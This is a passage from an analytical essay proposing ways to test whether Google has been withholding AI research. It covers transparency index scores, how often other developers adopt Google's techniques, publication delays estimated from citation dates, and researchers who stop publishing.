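An analyst could test for withholding better by dividing the Google papers in the same dataset into those about building and training large models, those about making models safe, and those about using them. Missing records should shrink all three groups by roughly the same proportion, whereas selective withholding should mainly shrink the first. Moving researchers to Gemini could also shrink the first group, so a fall in that group alone wouldn't prove secrecy. But if it shrank no more than the others, that would be good evidence against a broad clampdown on publishing frontier work. This test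 would need new categories, because the study subdivides only the safety papers, which are about 16% of the companies' output.

### What Google discloses about its models

Disclosure scores measure how much a developer has revealed about a model that is known to exist, so they don't require guessing how many papers are missing.

The best-known example is an annual index that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere began in 2023. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, with one point for each satisfactory answer. Google submitted its own answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives them in full. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

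| Subject | What Google disclosed | Google's reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Nothing | Competitors and security |
| Cost of the model | Nothing | Competitors |
| Public sources of training data | General types, such as web documents and code | Security |
| Amount of training data | Nothing | None given |
| Model size | Nothing | None given |
| Hardware | Type of chip, in groups of 8,960, but not how many groups | None given |

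Google received only 8 of the 34 points for the data, computing power, methods and other resources that go into a model. On computing power, it explained that exact figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". This is stronger evidence than any paper count, because Google says that it keeps technical information about its best models from rivals. But the answer concerns facts about a product and doesn't show that managers stopped anyone from publishing a paper.

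Other companies disclose as little as Google about some of these facts. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google, Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero on the group of questions about basic information on the model itself.

Google's total fell by 6 points between 2024 and 2025, but this may not reflect any new secrecy. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points. Google's loss was also not unusual, since Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer gained.

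The average score for all companies dropped from 58 to just under 41, partly because the 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average would be about 49.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. In 2024, when the index first asked companies to submit reports, they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. A company can raise its score this way without releasing more research. The index also has a possible conflict of interest because Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

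Most of the 100 questions, such as those on water use, government contracts and protection for whistleblowers, are irrelevant to the dispute about publication. A more useful score would keep only the dozen or so questions about a model's design, size, data, computing power and training methods. An analyst could use them to score the original paper or report on each of Google's main language models, from BERT in 2018 to the latest Gemini. Unlike the published index, these scores would cover several years before ChatGPT, and the questions would stay the same throughout.

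In the AI Index, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Fudan University's summary of the report adds that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. These findings fit a change across the leading laboratories better than one limited to Google.

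Companies can also publish results in a form that outsiders can't easily compare. Stanford HAI (2026) checked which of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks the developers of seven prominent models had reported. Only Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5, reported results on more than two. Google reported at most two for Gemini 3. The laboratories test their models internally but seldom publish the results on shared benchmarks.

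None of these scores would reveal research that nobody outside Google knows to ask about. For example, Google could answer every question about Gemini and still keep a new training method secret.

### Innovations that other developers adopt

When rivals build their models with methods that Google published, Google has clearly released something important, even if it published few papers. Cottier and colleagues measured this by taking techniques from a 2023 survey of large language models and tracing each one to the earliest publication that introduced it. They then read the papers on the ten publicly documented language models trained with the most computing power and recorded which techniques each model used.

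Developers had adopted Google's innovations most often, even with DeepMind's excluded. They had adopted OpenAI's about a third as often as Google's, and Meta and DeepMind came next. Google's innovations included the transformer and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. OpenAI's included instruction tuning, which means training a model on examples of requests and good responses.

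Some influential techniques come from very small papers. Cottier and colleagues cite two that Noam Shazeer wrote alone at Google, in 2019 and 2020. One describes a faster way for a transformer to generate text, and the other improves one of the transformer's layers.

These data also stop in June 2023. Repeating the count on 2026 models would probably still put Google near the top, because large language models still use the transformer. Ten such models would give Google ten adoptions for one 2017 paper, even if Google had published nothing useful since.

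The solution is to count only recent techniques. For models released in 2023, an analyst could look for techniques first published from 2020 to 2022, and for models released in 2026, techniques from 2023 to 2025. Both sets would have had about the same time to spread. If Google's techniques accounted for 16 of 40 adoptions in the earlier set and 6 of 40 in the later one, its share would have fallen from 40% to 15%. The analyst should also report the number of distinct techniques, because a single popular one could account for most of the adoptions.

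Even a large fall could mean only that other laboratories had better ideas. The method also works less well as companies become more secretive. Developers of the most capable models now reveal so little that an analyst would have to rely mainly on models with more detailed papers, and those models may use different techniques. A technique that Google keeps secret is missing from the count unless another laboratory discovers and publishes it, in which case that laboratory gets the credit.

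### How long papers wait

The reported embargo concerns time, so the most direct test would measure how long finished papers wait for release. Outsiders can't see when the authors finished, but the reference list gives a clue. AI researchers usually cite very recent work, so a paper that cites nothing from the six months before its release may have been waiting:

apparent wait = date of first posting − date of the newest preprint cited

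This could detect an embargo that a count would miss. In the earlier example, an invented company holds 60 of its 600 papers for six months. Suppose the apparent wait normally averages one month, with a standard deviation of two months. If nobody changes the references in the delayed papers, the average rises by 0.6 months. Chance would rarely move an average of 600 papers by more than about 0.3 months, so the embargo would be obvious.

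This method is weak because authors often update a paper just before they post it. If three-quarters of the delayed papers had fresh references, the average would rise by only 0.15 months, which could be due to chance. An analyst should therefore look for clues that are harder to update, such as which version of a competitor's model the authors tested. Patent applications can also help, because a company has good reason to file before it publishes. In the United States, they normally become public 18 months after filing. A growing gap between the filing date and the matching paper would suggest slower release.

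A long wait can have causes other than slow approval. Authors may hold a paper until a conference decides on it, and companies everywhere may have added legal checks. The analyst should therefore make the same measurement for Microsoft and Meta. No published study appears to have made this measurement for Google's research papers.

One documented delay involved a product, Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late in releasing the model's technical report and its model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results. British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments to release such documents. Because model release dates are public, an analyst could easily measure this kind of delay for every version of Gemini.

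### Authors who stop publishing

The test for departures, which follows people who published from Google before 2023, can also point to blocked or secret work if many of them stay at the company but stop publishing. Some will have a year without papers by chance. If a researcher averages two papers a year and they appear at random, the probability of a year with none is e⁻², or 13.5%. Of 500 such researchers, about 68 would publish nothing in a given year. Over two years the probability drops to 1.8%, or about nine people. Chance could therefore easily explain 40 researchers publishing nothing for one year, but 40 publishing nothing for two years would need another explanation.

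When a researcher stops publishing, the most likely explanation is often a new job. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* describes leading AI researchers leaving Google to found start-ups with billions of dollars from investors, including Google's venture fund. One of them, David Silver, founded Ineffable Intelligence. A founder who is busy hiring and raising money may publish nothing for a year or two.

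The long author lists on Google's Gemini reports can help identify the people who stayed. Someone who used to write several papers a year and now appears only on a Gemini report was probably still at Google and working on the model. An analyst would have to ask these researchers whether Google had blocked their papers, and some may not be free to answer. Nobody appears to have tracked Google's authors systematically in this way, although Nolan's account of what happened to the AlphaFold2 team is a small example.

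### Results that come to light later

Withheld results sometimes become public years later, when a former employee describes them, a court releases documents, or the company publishes a paper and mentions how long it has used the method. Unlike the statistical measures, these disclosures can identify particular results. For example, the Financial Times' sources described papers whose publication DeepMind had reportedly stopped.

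An analyst can't estimate a trend from these cases without allowing for the time they take to emerge. Suppose a company withholds 20 important results every year, and outsiders learn of two in the first year after each result, three more in the second and five more in the third. At the end of 2026 they would know of ten results from 2023, five from 2024 and two from 2025. The company would seem to be growing more open, although its behaviour had not changed. To compare years, an analyst should count only the cases that emerged within the same length of time after each result.

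Companies also hint at unpublished work in their own documents. In its answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that refinements to the model's architecture and optimisation methods had substantially improved training stability and efficiency, but it didn't explain what they were. An analyst could collect every such statement from Google's model reports and product announcements, then check after one, two and three years whether a paper has described the method. Because Google has said it achieved these results, the analyst would know in advance which papers to look for. Google chooses what to mention, and some refinements may be too minor for a paper, but a growing share of claims with no paper after two years would be more direct evidence of withholding than a fall in the company's total number of papers.
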